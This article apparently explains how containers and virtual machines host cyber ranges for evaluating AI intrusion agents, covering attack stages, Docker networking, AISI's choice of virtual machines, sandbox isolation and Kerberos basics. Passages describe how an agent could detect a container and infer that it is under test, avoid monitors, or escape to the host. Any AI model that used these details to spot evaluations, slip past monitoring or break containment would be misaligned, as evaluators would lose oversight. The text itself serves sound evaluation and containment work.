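# Containers and virtual machines as hosts for the networks that test AI intrusion

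## What an AI intrusion test needs from the machines beneath it

A cyber range is a closed network of imitation computers where people or programs can practise or measure attacks without harming real systems. *Cyber Ranges*, a one-page guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes ranges as interactive simulations of an organisation's local network, tools and applications, connected to a simulated internet. Government bodies, companies and universities use them to train staff, hold competitions and test products. AI researchers now also use them to find out how far an AI model gets when it tries to break into a network by itself.

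NIST's definition of a range allows for real hardware. But a test that has to run many times needs computers that software can create and delete on demand. In practice, these are containers, virtual machines or a mixture of the two. This hosting technology is the range's substrate.

### How a test runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models before release, began with a simpler format, the capture-the-flag task. A vulnerable server holds a secret string, the flag, and the player scores by finding it. These tasks are easy to mark because a program only has to compare two strings. But in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on the institute's work, Ghanem (2025) complained that they look little like a company's network. They consist of a handful of containers at best, all able to reach one another, and a quick scan reveals more or less everything. A cyber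 range adds barriers between parts of the network, computers that lead nowhere, and goals beyond finding a string.

The AI model runs outside the range. It produces text, and a controlling program turns some of that text into commands, runs them and returns the output. The model and the program together make up the agent. The commands run on the attacker machine, and the computers that the agent has to break into form the target network. In Inspect, AISI's open-source framework for AI tests, the controlling program stays outside the isolated environment and sends in the commands that the model requests (AISI, *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*). *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a set of eight ranges from Fudan University, instead puts the program inside the attacker machine and leaves only the model outside.

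At the hardest setting of *AgentCyberRange*, the agent is told only the addresses of one or more entry points to the network. It therefore starts with reconnaissance, probing the addresses it can reach to learn which computers answer and which services they offer. A service is a program that accepts connections over the network, such as a web server or a database. The agent then looks for a weakness in one of these services, such as a known flaw in an old version or an easily guessed password. If it manages to exploit one, it has a foothold, meaning that it can run commands on that computer, though usually only with that service's limited rights.

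Access to protected files and settings requires administrator rights, which on Linux belong to an account named root. Local privilege escalation means going from limited to higher rights on a computer one can already access. Lateral movement means going from one compromised computer to others in the same network, often with passwords or keys that the agent found on the first.

The layout of the network can make lateral movement hard. A typical range in *AgentCyberRange* has about twenty computers spread over three to seven subnetworks. Only three to six of the computers are on the intended route, and the rest are decoys or supporting services. Traffic can pass between subnetworks only through the few computers connected to both, so the agent has to take over one of them and relay its traffic through it. It then has to repeat its reconnaissance on the computers it can newly reach.

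Other tests divide an intrusion in much the same way. The agent in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) receives an entry point and objectives, but no script. It follows the Cyber Kill Chain, which models an attack as a series of phases, and MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. Its campaigns end with exfiltration, the copying of data out of the network. Some tests leave out the beginning of an intrusion. Ghanem said in 2025 that AISI's ranges assumed the attacker already had initial access, because there are many ways to get it and the institute wanted to know what an agent could do afterwards.

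A program has to check whether the agent reached its goal. Liu and colleagues tell the agent to leave a marker file on every computer it captures. If the task includes privilege escalation, the agent has to put the file in a directory owned by root, so that the file is evidence of full control. A program checks these directories at intervals and counts the captured computers. Ghanem wanted ranges to check for effects as well, such as whether stolen data left the network or an industrial controller changed its behaviour.

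An intrusion test needs many computers with restricted routes between them, and accounts with different rights on each. The checking program needs its own way into every computer, independent of the agent's route. Each attempt must also begin from the same state, because tunnels left open by a previous agent would make the test easier. Liu and colleagues reset the ranges between runs for this reason. Inspect creates a separate environment for each sample (a single test item), according to the framework's manual page, AISI's *Sandboxing*.

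### Kernels, containers, virtual machines and hypervisors

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls the computer's memory, files, hardware and processes (running programs). Programs open files and send data over the network through the kernel, which first checks whether the program's account has permission. These checks enforce the difference between an ordinary user and an administrator. A flaw in the kernel can let an intruder with an ordinary account gain administrator rights over the whole computer.

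A container is a group of processes that the kernel gives a separate view of files, users and the network. *What is a container?*, a guide from the container software company Docker, describes a container as having its own filesystem, network interfaces and hostname, with limits that its owner can set on memory and processor time. From the inside, it looks much like a separate computer, but no second operating system is running. Its files come from an image, a read-only package that can start any number of identical containers. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) advises that an image should hold only the programs and libraries its application needs. The host machine's kernel supplies everything else to all the containers on that machine.

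A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer that boots its own operating system with its own kernel. NIST's glossary entry *Virtual Machine (VM)* gives several definitions, the fullest being a complete stack of virtualized hardware, operating system and applications, all defined in software. The operating system inside, the guest, runs on what appear to be an ordinary processor, disk and network card, so it can be almost any operating system, as Microsoft points out, whereas a container has to match its host's.

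The hypervisor is the software that runs virtual machines. According to NIST's glossary entry for *hypervisor*, it manages the guest operating systems and controls the flow of instructions between them and the physical hardware. The resources it divides among the guests include processor time, memory, network connections and storage, according to NIST security guidance. Because each guest has only its allotted share, a Windows server and a Linux server can run side by side on one physical machine, the host.

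From the hardware up to the application, the layers are these:

| Layer | Range of virtual machines | Range of containers |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Processor, memory and disks of the physical host | The same |
| Shared software | Hypervisor | One kernel for all the containers |
| Operating system of each imitation computer | A full one, with its own kernel | System files only, without a kernel |
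| Application | For example a web server | For example a web server |

Containers and virtual machines differ in the third row of the table. Liu and colleagues ran their experiments on a server with Linux kernel 5.15. A container in one of their ranges may hold a wiki or a database, with whatever system files its image supplies, but every container runs on that same kernel. In a range of virtual machines, each target could have a different kernel, and the designer could choose an old one.

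The shared kernel keeps containers apart, while the hypervisor separates virtual machines with a hardware boundary, which Docker calls the stronger isolation. People often combine the two, and a cloud server is usually a virtual machine that runs many containers. A test range built from containers on such a server is still a container range, because the agent moves between containers and all of its targets depend on one kernel.

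### The attacker machine and the target network

Test designers choose where an AI agent runs separately from what it attacks, so an agent that "ran in a container" did not necessarily attack containers. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), for example, has models work through cyber-range exercises in a Kali Linux environment. Kali is a version of Linux stocked with attack tools, so that description covers only the attacker's side, and the targets could be containers or virtual machines.

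Inspect's configuration files distinguish the two sides by name. The manual's example defines a container called "default", where the agent's commands run unless the tester directs them elsewhere, and another called "victim". Each has its own image and memory limit, half a gigabyte for "default" and one gigabyte for "victim". Inspect can also use virtual machines through add-ons for Proxmox and Vagrant, two tools for managing them.

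The attacking machine and its targets can run on different kinds of host. In *Sandboxing the Cyberspace for Cybersecurity Education and Learning*, Karagiannis, Magkos and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to give each student a private practice network. They noted that Kali's attack tools can run in a container instead of a virtual machine. Their set-up could not run Windows targets in containers, so they ran those as virtual machines under KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. The arrangement works the same way whether a person or a model issues the commands.

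The attacker machine only has to run its tools and connect to the entry point. A container can do this even when the targets are a different kind of machine. Liu and colleagues' attacker container includes programs for logging in to Windows computers and handling Windows network protocols, although *AgentCyberRange* does not test attacks on Windows domains, the groups of computers that organisations manage through Microsoft's Active Directory. An evaluator may still want a virtual machine for the attacker, for safety. AISI warns that a capable model may gain root rights inside its own container, and recommends virtual machines for high-risk tests. This choice affects how well the test confines the agent, but the attacks the agent can attempt depend on what hosts the target network.

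### What a target can offer, and how often a test can run

A container is a good enough target for many attacks. A flawed web application has the same flaw whether or not it has its own kernel, and a password left in a file is just as useful to an intruder. Liu and colleagues cover twelve categories of technique using only containers, including privilege escalation, the reuse of stolen credentials and the evasion of defensive software. Virtual machines also allow attacks that need a particular kernel or an operating system other than Linux.

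A virtual machine also takes more processor time, memory and storage than a container, because it has to boot its own operating system and keep it running. A range multiplies this overhead by the number of its computers. A container has no operating system to boot, so it starts in about a second, according to Docker.

Testing a model takes many attempts, which adds to the expense. A language model may issue different commands each time it is run on the same network, so a single success or failure is weak evidence of what it can do. Liu and colleagues gave six agents three attempts at each of eight ranges, at three levels of hints. This took 432 attempts, each limited to two hours, and changing a prompt or adding another model would require more. Ghanem spoke of hundreds or thousands of runs, and of the short time that AISI often has with a model before its release.

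An evaluator with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between more complete computers, which let the agent try more kinds of attack, and lighter ones, which allow more attempts and so a more precise estimate of how often the agent succeeds. AISI chose virtual machines for its ranges despite its short deadlines.

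## How a network of containers imitates a network of computers

A container range starts as one Linux machine, either a physical server or a large virtual machine. Software such as Docker divides it into containers, fills each with programs and files, and connects them into networks.

### Dividing up one machine

Namespaces, a feature of the Linux kernel, hide containers on the same machine from each other. According to Debian's manual page *namespaces*, a namespace wraps a system-wide resource so that the processes inside appear to have their own copy of it. Linux has eight types. The process namespace gives a container its own list of running programs, numbered from 1, which omits programs running elsewhere on the machine. The mount namespace gives the container its own files. The network namespace gives it its own interfaces, addresses and ports, so ten containers can each run a web server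 on port 80. The other five types isolate hostnames, clocks, messages between processes, user IDs and control groups.

Linux keeps account names and passwords in files, so a container with its own files has its own accounts. A user namespace also numbers those accounts separately from the host's, so root inside the container can correspond to an unprivileged account outside. Docker doesn't use user namespaces unless the administrator turns them on.

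Control groups, unlike namespaces, stop one container from using up the whole machine's memory. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015) describes them as a tree in which every process belongs to exactly one group. A new process starts in its parent's group, so a program cannot get around a limit by launching copies of itself. The kernel can also divide a resource among the active groups in proportion to their weights. A container with weight 100 that competes for the processor with one of weight 300 gets a quarter of the processor time, and gets all of it when the other is idle.

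By default, a container has no limits on memory or processor time, according to Docker's *Resource constraints*, and this could distort a test of an AI agent. If the agent runs a password-guessing program on the attacker machine, the targets on the same physical host may slow down, and the agent may fail only because a server took too long to answer. A careful range builder therefore sets limits for every container.

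The software comes from images. Docker's *Storage drivers* explains that an image is a stack of layers, each of which contains only the differences from the layer beneath. A designer might start with a layer of Ubuntu's system files, add an old version of a web application, and then add a configuration file that contains a password. When Docker starts a container, it puts an empty writable layer on top. If a program in the container changes a file from the image, Docker copies the file into the top layer and changes the copy, so the image stays the same. In Docker's demonstration, five containers shared an image of 7.75 megabytes, and each added only about 36 kilobytes.

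Deleting a container also deletes its writable layer, along with anything an agent left there. Volumes are storage areas outside the layers. Docker recommends them for databases, and they can outlast the container, so a range builder who uses them has to recreate them between attempts.

### Joining containers into networks

Docker connects containers through virtual bridges. A bridge is software that passes data between containers, as a network switch does between the computers plugged into it. According to Docker's *Bridge network driver*, containers on the same bridge can reach all of one another's ports, while firewall rules on the physical host block traffic between separate bridges. Containers can also look each other up by name on networks that the range builder defines. A container can join two bridges at once.

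Containers can also reach the internet by default. A range builder can prevent this with the "internal" setting, which, according to Docker, cuts a network off from the outside. A bridge joins only containers on the same physical host and becomes unstable at about 1,000 containers. Larger ranges can use overlay networks, which join containers on several hosts.

A Compose file is a text file that lists the containers, the image for each, and the networks each one joins. Docker builds the range from this file, so anyone with the file and the images can build the same range.

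Kubernetes does a similar job across many machines. *Container-Based Networks* (Scarbrough, 2019) used it to build a practice network that would run on affordable equipment. Each machine in a Kubernetes cluster is a node, and the smallest unit Kubernetes runs is a pod, which usually holds a single container. The administrator declares which pods should exist, and Kubernetes places them on nodes and replaces any that fail. By default, every pod can reach every other pod, so whoever builds the practice network has to add rules to separate its subnetworks.

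### Three servers on two networks

Docker's manual contains a small example of a separated network with a proxy, an application and a database. Only the application can reach both of the others. The minimal range below follows the same pattern, with a web server, a database and a file server on two networks. Only the web server is on both.

| Container | Address on the front network | Address on the back network |
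|---|---|---|
| Attacker machine | 172.20.0.10 | None |
| Web server | 172.20.0.20 | 172.21.0.20 |
| Database | None | 172.21.0.30 |
| File server | None | 172.21.0.40 |

The agent begins on the attacker machine and requests a web page from 172.20.0.20. The packet leaves through the machine's network interface, which is one end of a virtual cable. The other end plugs into the front bridge, which passes the packet to the web server's cable. There the kernel delivers it to the program listening on port 80. The packet never reaches a real network card, and the same kernel handles it at both ends. To the agent, the web server looks like an ordinary computer with an open port. Only the speed might seem odd, since test packets between containers in Docker's examples return in less than a tenth of a millisecond.

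If the agent sends a packet straight to the database, it gets no answer, because the database is not connected to the front bridge and the physical host's firewall rules drop traffic between the two bridges.

Suppose the agent then finds a flaw in the web application that lets it run commands on the web server. It sees the hostname that the designer chose and the usual Linux directories. The process list contains little besides the web server program, which is process number 1, and its helper processes. The server has two network interfaces, each with its own address, so the agent can tell that there is a back network. The application's configuration file contains the database's name and password, which the application needs to connect to it.

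The web server's image probably contains no scanning tools, and it may lack even the usual command for listing network interfaces. The agent can copy tools over, or it can leave them on the attacker machine and set up a tunnel by starting a relay program on the web server. A packet for the database then crosses the front bridge to the relay, which sends the contents on through the web server's other interface and over the back bridge. The database registers a connection from the web server's address, 172.21.0.20, rather than from the attacker machine.

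The agent logs in to the database with the stolen password and can now read the company's records, although a database login does not by itself let it run commands on the underlying computer. The records include a password that an employee also uses on the file server. The agent logs in there through SSH, the standard service for remote command lines on Linux. It finds a few more processes than on the web server, because the designer had to start SSH as well as the file-sharing program, and it can open any document the employee has permission to read.

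Every step so far would work the same way on three real Linux servers, because it depends only on programs, files and network connections. A network like this is therefore a fair test of whether an agent can break into a web application, recognise a useful password, and use a compromised computer to connect to a network it could not reach before.

### What the three servers lack

The imitation is weaker when the agent tries to gain higher privileges or keep its access. When a real server boots, the kernel starts a service manager (systemd on most Linux systems), which then starts everything else, including remote login, logging and scheduled jobs. A Docker container has no boot sequence. Docker starts one program, and the container stops when that program exits. Docker's *Run multiple processes in a container* recommends running one service per container and using a tiny start-up program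 rather than systemd.

A container that holds only a web server lacks some of the routes that intruders commonly use on an ordinary server. These include scheduled jobs that run as root but call a script that any user can edit, services whose settings have loose permissions, and start-up settings that an intruder can change to keep access after a reboot. Crashes also have different effects in a container. If the agent crashes the main program, the whole container stops, along with every program the agent was running there. On a real server, the other programs would keep running. Scarbrough notes that Docker may restart the stopped container, depending on how the administrator configured it.

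Designers can put much of this back by using a start-up script or a small process manager to run SSH, a job scheduler and a web server side by side. LXC, an older container system, is designed to run many services in one container, as a virtual machine does. The gap therefore comes more from Docker's conventions than from the shared kernel. But filling it takes work, and filling it only partly can make a test too easy. A real server has dozens of harmless services and jobs around the faulty one. If a container has a job scheduler only because the designer wanted to plant a faulty job, the scheduler's presence is a hint.

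The agent also cannot reach the firewall between the two networks. Docker keeps the firewall's rules in the physical host's network namespace, so an agent with root rights on all three servers could neither read nor change them. In a company, the router or firewall is a computer with its own login and flaws, and an intruder who captures it can open new routes. Scarbrough put routers in containers, but the routing software had to change the kernel's routing table, so these containers ran in privileged mode, which gives a container root access to the physical host's disk and network. That is a poor choice for a range where an AI agent tries to capture everything it can reach. Docker can also grant a narrower permission that covers only a container's own network settings.

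Security monitoring has a similar problem. Companies often install software on each server that records which programs start and which files they open, and this software gets much of its information from the kernel. Falco, an open-source monitor of this kind, runs once per Linux system rather than once per container, because all the containers share one kernel. Linux's own audit system does not run in an ordinary container because it needs the physical host's user and process namespaces, as a reply in the mailing-list thread *"service auditd start" fails inside a container* explains.

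An agent in a container range is therefore unlikely to have to avoid or switch off a kernel-level monitor on a target. Monitors that read log files or network traffic can run in containers, so a range can still test whether an agent sets them off. A monitor on the physical host is useful to the evaluator because it records what happens in every container, and the agent cannot tamper with it unless the agent escapes its container.

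An agent can also find out that it is in a container. The standard Linux command *systemd-detect-virt* distinguishes containers from virtual machines and prints "docker" in a Docker container. If the container runs inside a virtual machine, the command reports only the container unless the user asks about the virtual machine. Other clues are the short process list and the fact that all three servers report the kernel version and total memory of the same underlying machine.

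How much this matters depends on the server. Companies do run web applications and databases in containers, so the agent learns little from finding that one of these is in a container. A file server on which employees have accounts is less likely to run in one. An agent that finds one there might conclude that the network is a test, or spend its time trying to break out to the physical host, which is usually not part of the task. Virtual machines also leave traces, and the same command can detect more than a dozen kinds. But so many company servers are virtual machines that an agent learns less from finding itself on one.

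### Container ranges in teaching and research

Universities built container ranges for students, largely to save money and hardware, before AI researchers needed them. *A novel autonomous container-based platform for cybersecurity training and research* (Chouliaras et al., 2023) describes Labtainers, a set of 50 Linux exercises whose containers are packed into a single virtual machine that an instructor can hand out. The range the paper itself presents runs Docker containers on OpenStack, software for running a private cloud, partly for stronger isolation between exercises.

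GoibhniUWE, an open-source range from 2024, can run such a network on little hardware. Its designers ran it in one virtual machine with four processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. With 16 containers, including ten vulnerable services, an attacker machine and a full set of logging tools, it used an average of 29% of processor capacity. In an eight-hour contest, up to twelve people at a time attacked eleven services, and average use stayed below half of processor capacity and below 4.5 gigabytes of memory. The services come from Vulhub, a public collection of more than 500 deliberately vulnerable set-ups. They can be placed on an "external" and an "internal" network, with at least one container on both, much like the three-server example.

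The designers also tried to run Splunk Attack Range, which uses virtual machines, on the same hardware. The machine crashed twice. The range started with eight processors and 12 gigabytes of memory, but only without its Windows server. The two ranges contain different software, so this is only a rough comparison of containers with virtual machines.

A range at Karlstad University in Sweden is much larger. Martucci, Magnusson and colleagues report in *The Cyber Range Lite* that 42 students and eight guests used it between January and March 2025, each with a private network, or "world". The university's earlier range ran on virtual machines in Google's cloud and cost €150 per world per month. Students had to share its worlds, where they found what others had left behind, passed flags to each other and experienced crashes. With containers, each student had a separate world and could reset it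 in about 30 seconds.

Martucci and colleagues say a world has more than 100 hosts, but they list only 21 services: five that hold 13 challenges, 15 decoys and one entry point. The larger figure may be what the design allows. A world of 21 services is about the size of a typical network in *AgentCyberRange*. The whole range ran on one server with 40 processor cores and 755 gigabytes of memory, of which it used about 100 gigabytes on average. If all fifty people had a world running, that comes to about 2 gigabytes per world and less than 100 megabytes per service.

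Neither university range has Windows targets. GoibhniUWE supports only Linux, and the Karlstad team plans to add Windows scenarios and support for the virtual-machine manager Proxmox.

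## How a network of virtual machines is built

Windows targets need virtual machines because each virtual machine has its own kernel. The hypervisor has to imitate a real computer closely enough for that kernel to boot.

### The computer that a guest boots on

Some hypervisors run directly on the hardware (type 1), and others run on top of an ordinary operating system (type 2). Chandramouli (2018), in *Security Recommendations for Server-based Hypervisor Platforms*, compares a hypervisor to an operating system, which keeps programs apart and shares the hardware among them. A hypervisor does the same for virtual machines.

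Most of a guest's instructions run directly on the real processor, at close to full speed. Modern processors have a mode for this, in which the guest's kernel can do its usual privileged work. Certain instructions still pause the guest and pass control to the hypervisor. The hypervisor also decides which guest runs on which processor core at any moment, so the guests can have more virtual cores in total than the host has real ones, as long as they are not all busy at once.

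The guest's memory appears to start at address zero, and its size is whatever the designer chose. A table translates each of these addresses into an address in the host's physical memory. The guest has no address for any memory outside its share, so even its kernel cannot read another guest's data. The guest's disk is usually a large file on the physical host.

A virtual machine's network cards and other devices can take several forms, according to Chandramouli. With emulation, software imitates a real model of card, so the guest can use that card's normal driver. This is slow, but it suits old or unusual operating systems. Paravirtualization uses a simpler device that exists only in virtual machines, which is faster but requires a driver written for it. A hypervisor can also give a guest a real device, or a share of one, though a range seldom needs this.

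*Setting up a proxmox host*, a Portland State University course page, lists the commands for creating a virtual machine in Proxmox. The commands give an Ubuntu Linux machine four processor cores, 4 gigabytes of memory, a 32-gigabyte disk and one paravirtual network card. Proxmox runs its virtual machines on KVM, and the program QEMU supplies their emulated devices.

When a virtual machine starts, its emulated firmware finds a bootable disk and runs a small program from it that loads the kernel. The kernel detects the processor, memory and devices, then starts the service manager. Because the kernel is a file on the guest's disk, a designer can install an old kernel on one server without affecting the others. A full boot also provides most of what the three container servers lacked, such as scheduled jobs, start-up settings that take effect after a reboot, and a separate audit system on each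 server.

### Switches and firewalls

Virtual network cards connect to virtual switches on the physical host. Proxmox can use Linux bridges, as Docker does, or a more configurable software switch called Open vSwitch. Proxmox can also extend a virtual network across several physical hosts, as the storage company NetApp explains.

A designer could rebuild the network of a web server, a database and a file server with virtual machines and the same two bridges. When the agent requests a web page, the attacker machine's kernel sends the packet through its virtual network card to the front bridge, which passes it to the web server's card and then to the web server's kernel. In the container version, one kernel did all of this. The web server now has its own kernel, so an intruder with root rights there can change its routes and firewall rules without special permission from the host.

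The designer can also put a firewall between the two networks. The firewall is another virtual machine with a network card on each bridge, and it can run the same software as a real company's firewall. Unlike Docker's rules between bridges, it is a machine the agent can attack, so an agent that takes control of it can open a route the designer had closed.

NIST's *Secure Virtual Network Configuration for Virtual Machine (VM) Protection* covers segmentation, redundant paths, firewalls and traffic monitoring. NIST wrote it for people who protect real servers, but a range that imitates a company needs much the same equipment. For example, a virtual switch can copy passing traffic to a monitoring machine. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, AI agents defend the network as well as attack it. The defending agents work from their own virtual machines and have administrator access to the monitoring systems,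 while the attacking agent works from a separate machine.

ATT&CK Evaluations, a programme that tests security products against imitations of known attackers, publishes the layout of its networks. The ATT&CK Evaluations (2025) network, built for attacks in the style of the hacking groups Scattered Spider and Mustang Panda, contains two separate company domains. One is used to test whether products detect an attack, the other to test whether they block it. Each domain is partly on the company's premises and partly in the cloud. The attackers have their own machines, and other machines simulate harmless outsiders.

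### Templates, copies and snapshots

A network like this takes a long time to set up. ATT&CK Evaluations uses Ansible, a tool that configures many computers from written instructions, and warns that configuration may take one to three hours even after the machines exist. An evaluator can't repeat that before every attempt, so range builders configure the machines once and copy the result.

The original is called a template. Ten full copies of Portland State's 32-gigabyte Ubuntu template could take up to 320 gigabytes. Copy-on-write disks avoid most of this. Each new machine gets a nearly empty disk file that refers to the template's disk, called the backing file. The guest reads blocks it has never changed from the backing file. When it writes to a block, the new version goes into the machine's own file, and later reads come from there. Docker's image layers use the same idea, but Docker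 copies whole files, while a virtual disk copies small blocks regardless of which files they belong to.

The template's disk must then stay unchanged, because every copy depends on it. Copies can also serve as backing files for further copies, forming a chain. QEMU (2020) lists operations for managing these chains, including one that merges files to shorten the chain and one that fills a copy with its backing file's data. Some of these operations take a long time because they move so much data, and QEMU can slow them down to reduce their effect on running machines.

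Copies of a template start out identical, including their hostnames, so Portland State's template includes cloud-init, a program that gives each copy its own settings when it first boots. The template also includes QEMU's guest agent, a program that lets the physical host run commands inside the guest without using the network. An intrusion test needs an independent way for its checking program to access the guest, and the guest agent can provide one, although an intruder with root access could turn it off.

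A full snapshot of a running virtual machine contains the state of its processor, memory and devices, as well as the contents of every writable disk, according to QEMU's documentation. When an evaluator restores it, the machine resumes where it left off, with programs open and users logged in. A fresh container has the right files, but its programs have to start again. The difference matters if the designer wants the agent to find, for example, an administrator's session that has been open since the morning.

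Restoring a network takes more care than restoring a single machine. If the builder takes a snapshot of the web server at 10:00 and of the database at 10:05, the web server may resume with a connection that the database has already closed. A restored machine's clock may also show the time of the snapshot until something corrects it, and some login systems reject requests with the wrong time. A careful builder saves and restores all the machines together, then checks that the network still works before the agent starts.

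If the evaluator needs only clean disks, QEMU can write all changes to a temporary file and leave the original disk unchanged. To run several attempts at once, the evaluator makes several sets of copies, with each set on its own bridges. The sets can use the same internal addresses because no traffic passes between them.

### AISI's choice of virtual machines

AISI could have built its ranges from containers. Its test framework, Inspect, already ran flat networks of them. Ghanem explained in his February 2025 talk why the institute chose not to use them for the ranges.

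Ghanem complained that most capture-the-flag tasks test skill with a single operating system, Linux. He wanted them to include Windows, which is common in company networks, and real-time operating systems, which often control industrial equipment. He also objected that the tasks' flat layouts require little exploration. Exploration bores human players, so challenge designers have little reason to include it, but Ghanem thought it probably involved the bottlenecks most worth measuring. Good defensive monitoring was also rare in the tasks, and he would probably want to check first whether an agent can avoid being caught.

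Ready-made cyber ranges did not suit the institute either. Some were designed for the reinforcement-learning systems of the early 2020s, which have different weaknesses from language models. Others were designed to teach people about a single vulnerability and contained little to confuse the player. Software can generate ranges by combining weaknesses from a stock list, but Ghanem said this makes it hard to plant a coherent trail, such as a PDF in one part of the network that explains how another part works. He suspected that good ranges are scarce partly because the people able to build them are busy defending real networks.

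The institute considered keeping containers and adding Kubernetes tools such as Cilium, which controls the traffic between pods, to imitate firewalls and separate subnetworks. Ghanem said the institute rejected this plan because it would still be hard to host operating systems other than Linux and to set up realistic network monitoring.

AISI instead installed a hypervisor on powerful bare-metal servers, which are physical machines with no virtualization layer underneath, and ran the ranges' virtual machines on it. On a typical cloud server, the same design would have required nested virtualization, meaning virtual machines inside a virtual machine. Ghanem said the approach gave the institute deep control over the network and let it run almost any kind of guest, as well as unpatched commercial software, fairly safely. The team was exploring Proxmox and Vagrant and had gone furthest with Proxmox.

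### Limits of containers and habits of challenge builders

Ghanem described the faults as "memes", habits that new challenges copy from old ones, rather than blaming containers for all of them. He said a builder could probably patch each one, but AISI preferred to start from scratch. Container ranges published since then show how much patching can achieve.

| Fault | Cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
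| Every computer can reach every other | Habit | Liu and colleagues spread about twenty containers over three to seven subnetworks |
| Few false trails | Habit | 15 of the 21 services that Martucci and colleagues list are decoys |
| The score depends only on finding a string | Habit | A program can check for stolen data or changed settings on either substrate |
| Linux is the only operating system | Limit of containers on a Linux host | Karagiannis and colleagues had to run their Windows targets as virtual machines |
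| Little defensive monitoring | Partly habit, partly a limit | Containers can monitor logs and traffic, but Falco runs once for the whole host |

Only the restriction to Linux would rule out containers by itself, and only for the computers that need another operating system.

Ghanem's argument about monitoring is weaker because he made it about network monitoring, which containers handle fairly well, since a program on the bridge can inspect all the traffic that passes. His argument would have been stronger if he had made it about the kernel-level security software that companies install on each server, which an agent is unlikely to encounter on a container target.

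His point about firewalls is similar. Cilium can block a connection as firmly as a firewall machine can, so a container range can test whether an agent finds the one permitted route, but it doesn't give the agent a firewall to break into. The PDF trail, however, depends entirely on the designer's effort, because a PDF is as easy to put in a container as in a virtual machine.

An evaluator interested only in Linux web applications, stolen passwords and routes between subnetworks could therefore address most of Ghanem's complaints with containers alone. AISI wanted to test more than these, and *Inspect Cyber*, its announcement of software for building hacking tests, mentions ranges that simulate Active Directory, company networks and critical national infrastructure.

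### The Inspect sandboxing toolkit

AISI continued to use containers for other tests. In August 2025 it released the Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit, which has three plugins that run a model's commands in an isolated environment, or sandbox. AISI said it used all three and had helped its American counterpart, CAISI, and the research organisations METR and Apollo Research to adopt the toolkit.

The Docker Compose plugin runs several containers together and is the easiest to start with. The Kubernetes plugin supports more complex environments and starts or stops containers as demand changes. AISI's *inspect k8s sandbox* presents the Kubernetes plugin as a way to run agent tests securely at scale. The Proxmox plugin runs virtual machines, which AISI recommends for high-risk tests. Ghanem had chosen Proxmox mainly for realism, whereas AISI recommends it for containment.

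A tester uses much the same commands with each plugin, but a range built for one doesn't always work with another. According to AISI's current manual, the Kubernetes plugin accepts Docker's configuration files, but the Proxmox and Vagrant plugins do not. A designer can therefore move a container range from a laptop to a large cluster fairly easily, but has to prepare new disks to turn it into virtual machines. AISI's *Inspect Extensions* also lists a plugin the institute wrote for virtual machines in Amazon's EC2 cloud.

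The toolkit comes with a protocol that classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling isolation restricts which tools the model may use and whether it can run code. Host isolation stops the model from escaping to the host machine or damaging it. Network isolation controls the model's contact with outside systems, including the internet. An intrusion test gives up most tooling isolation because the agent needs to run commands to attack anything. The evaluator therefore has to rely on host and network isolation.

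Using virtual machines improves host isolation but not network isolation. A virtual machine with an open internet connection can still attack strangers' computers. Container ranges carry the same risk, which a designer using Inspect can overlook because the configuration Inspect generates for Docker allows no network access. A range needs its own configuration file to define its networks, and that file completely replaces the default. The containers then have Docker's usual internet access unless the designer makes the networks internal.

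### Why a separate kernel contains an agent better

People call both containers and virtual machines "isolated", but shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026) points out that different kinds of sandbox have different boundaries and fail in different ways. Programs in a container send their requests, such as to open a file or start a process, straight to the physical host's kernel. Linux accepts several hundred kinds of request, and a mistake in how it handles any of them might give a program control of the kernel. Namespaces and control groups would then offer no protection, because the kernel enforces them. The intruder could reach the physical host and every other container on it.

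In a virtual machine, the same requests go to the guest's kernel. An agent that takes over this kernel controls the whole guest but nothing outside it. To escape the guest, it would need another flaw, in the hypervisor or the imitation devices, which usually give a guest far fewer ways to interact with the host than a full kernel gives a container. Some hypervisors run their device software in a separate virtual machine, as Chandramouli notes, which can limit the damage from a flaw in that software.

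Either boundary can be breached, because both kernels and hypervisors can have flaws. According to Inspect's manual, users of its Docker sandbox are responsible for installing security updates for Docker and the host's operating system. By default, Inspect prevents containers from writing to the host's files.

Docker itself uses virtual machines to contain AI agents. Its *Isolation layers* describes a product that runs each coding agent in a microVM, a stripped-down virtual machine with its own Linux kernel, so that the agent can reach the user's files and processes only where the user allows it.

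The boundary matters even more in an intrusion test, where the agent's task is to find flaws and gain higher privileges. In a container range, the targets run on the same kernel that protects the evaluator's server, so the evaluator has to keep that kernel patched. With virtual machines, the evaluator can patch the host and leave the guests as vulnerable as the test requires. The fairly safe use of unpatched software that Ghanem described depends on this separation.

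In 2025 AISI still worried mainly that agents would damage its systems by accident, but it was already running more tests in which agents deliberately tried to escape. In March 2026 it introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which measures how well agents can break out of containers. *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* advises matching the containment to the risk of the work.

An evaluator who needs a virtual machine only for containment can put an entire container range inside one. This protects the physical host without giving the agent any new kinds of attack to try.

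## Windows computers and Active Directory domains

A container range on a Linux host has no Windows computers, which rules out most attacks on a Windows domain. Active Directory is the Microsoft system that manages a domain's users and computers. Its database, called the directory, has an entry for every user, computer and group. Windows servers called domain controllers hold copies of the directory and check logins against it.

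An administrator has to join each computer to the domain. This creates a directory account for the computer, with its own password, and the computer then relies on the domain controllers to verify its users' identities. A large organisation may have several domains. Domains that share one configuration and trust each other's users form a forest. Administrators can also set up a trust between two forests, for example after a merger, so that staff in one can use services in the other.

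### How a login works

A standalone Linux server checks a password against a file on its own disk. In a domain, the domain controller checks passwords, normally through a ticket-based protocol called Kerberos.

To open a shared folder on a file server, an employee first logs in to her workstation with her password. The workstation turns the password into a key, uses the key to encrypt the current time, and sends the result to the domain controller. The directory contains the same key, so the domain controller can decrypt the message and verify that she knows the password without the password crossing the network. It sends back a ticket-granting ticket, encrypted with a key that only domain controllers hold. The workstation keeps this ticket for some hours as proof that she has logged in.

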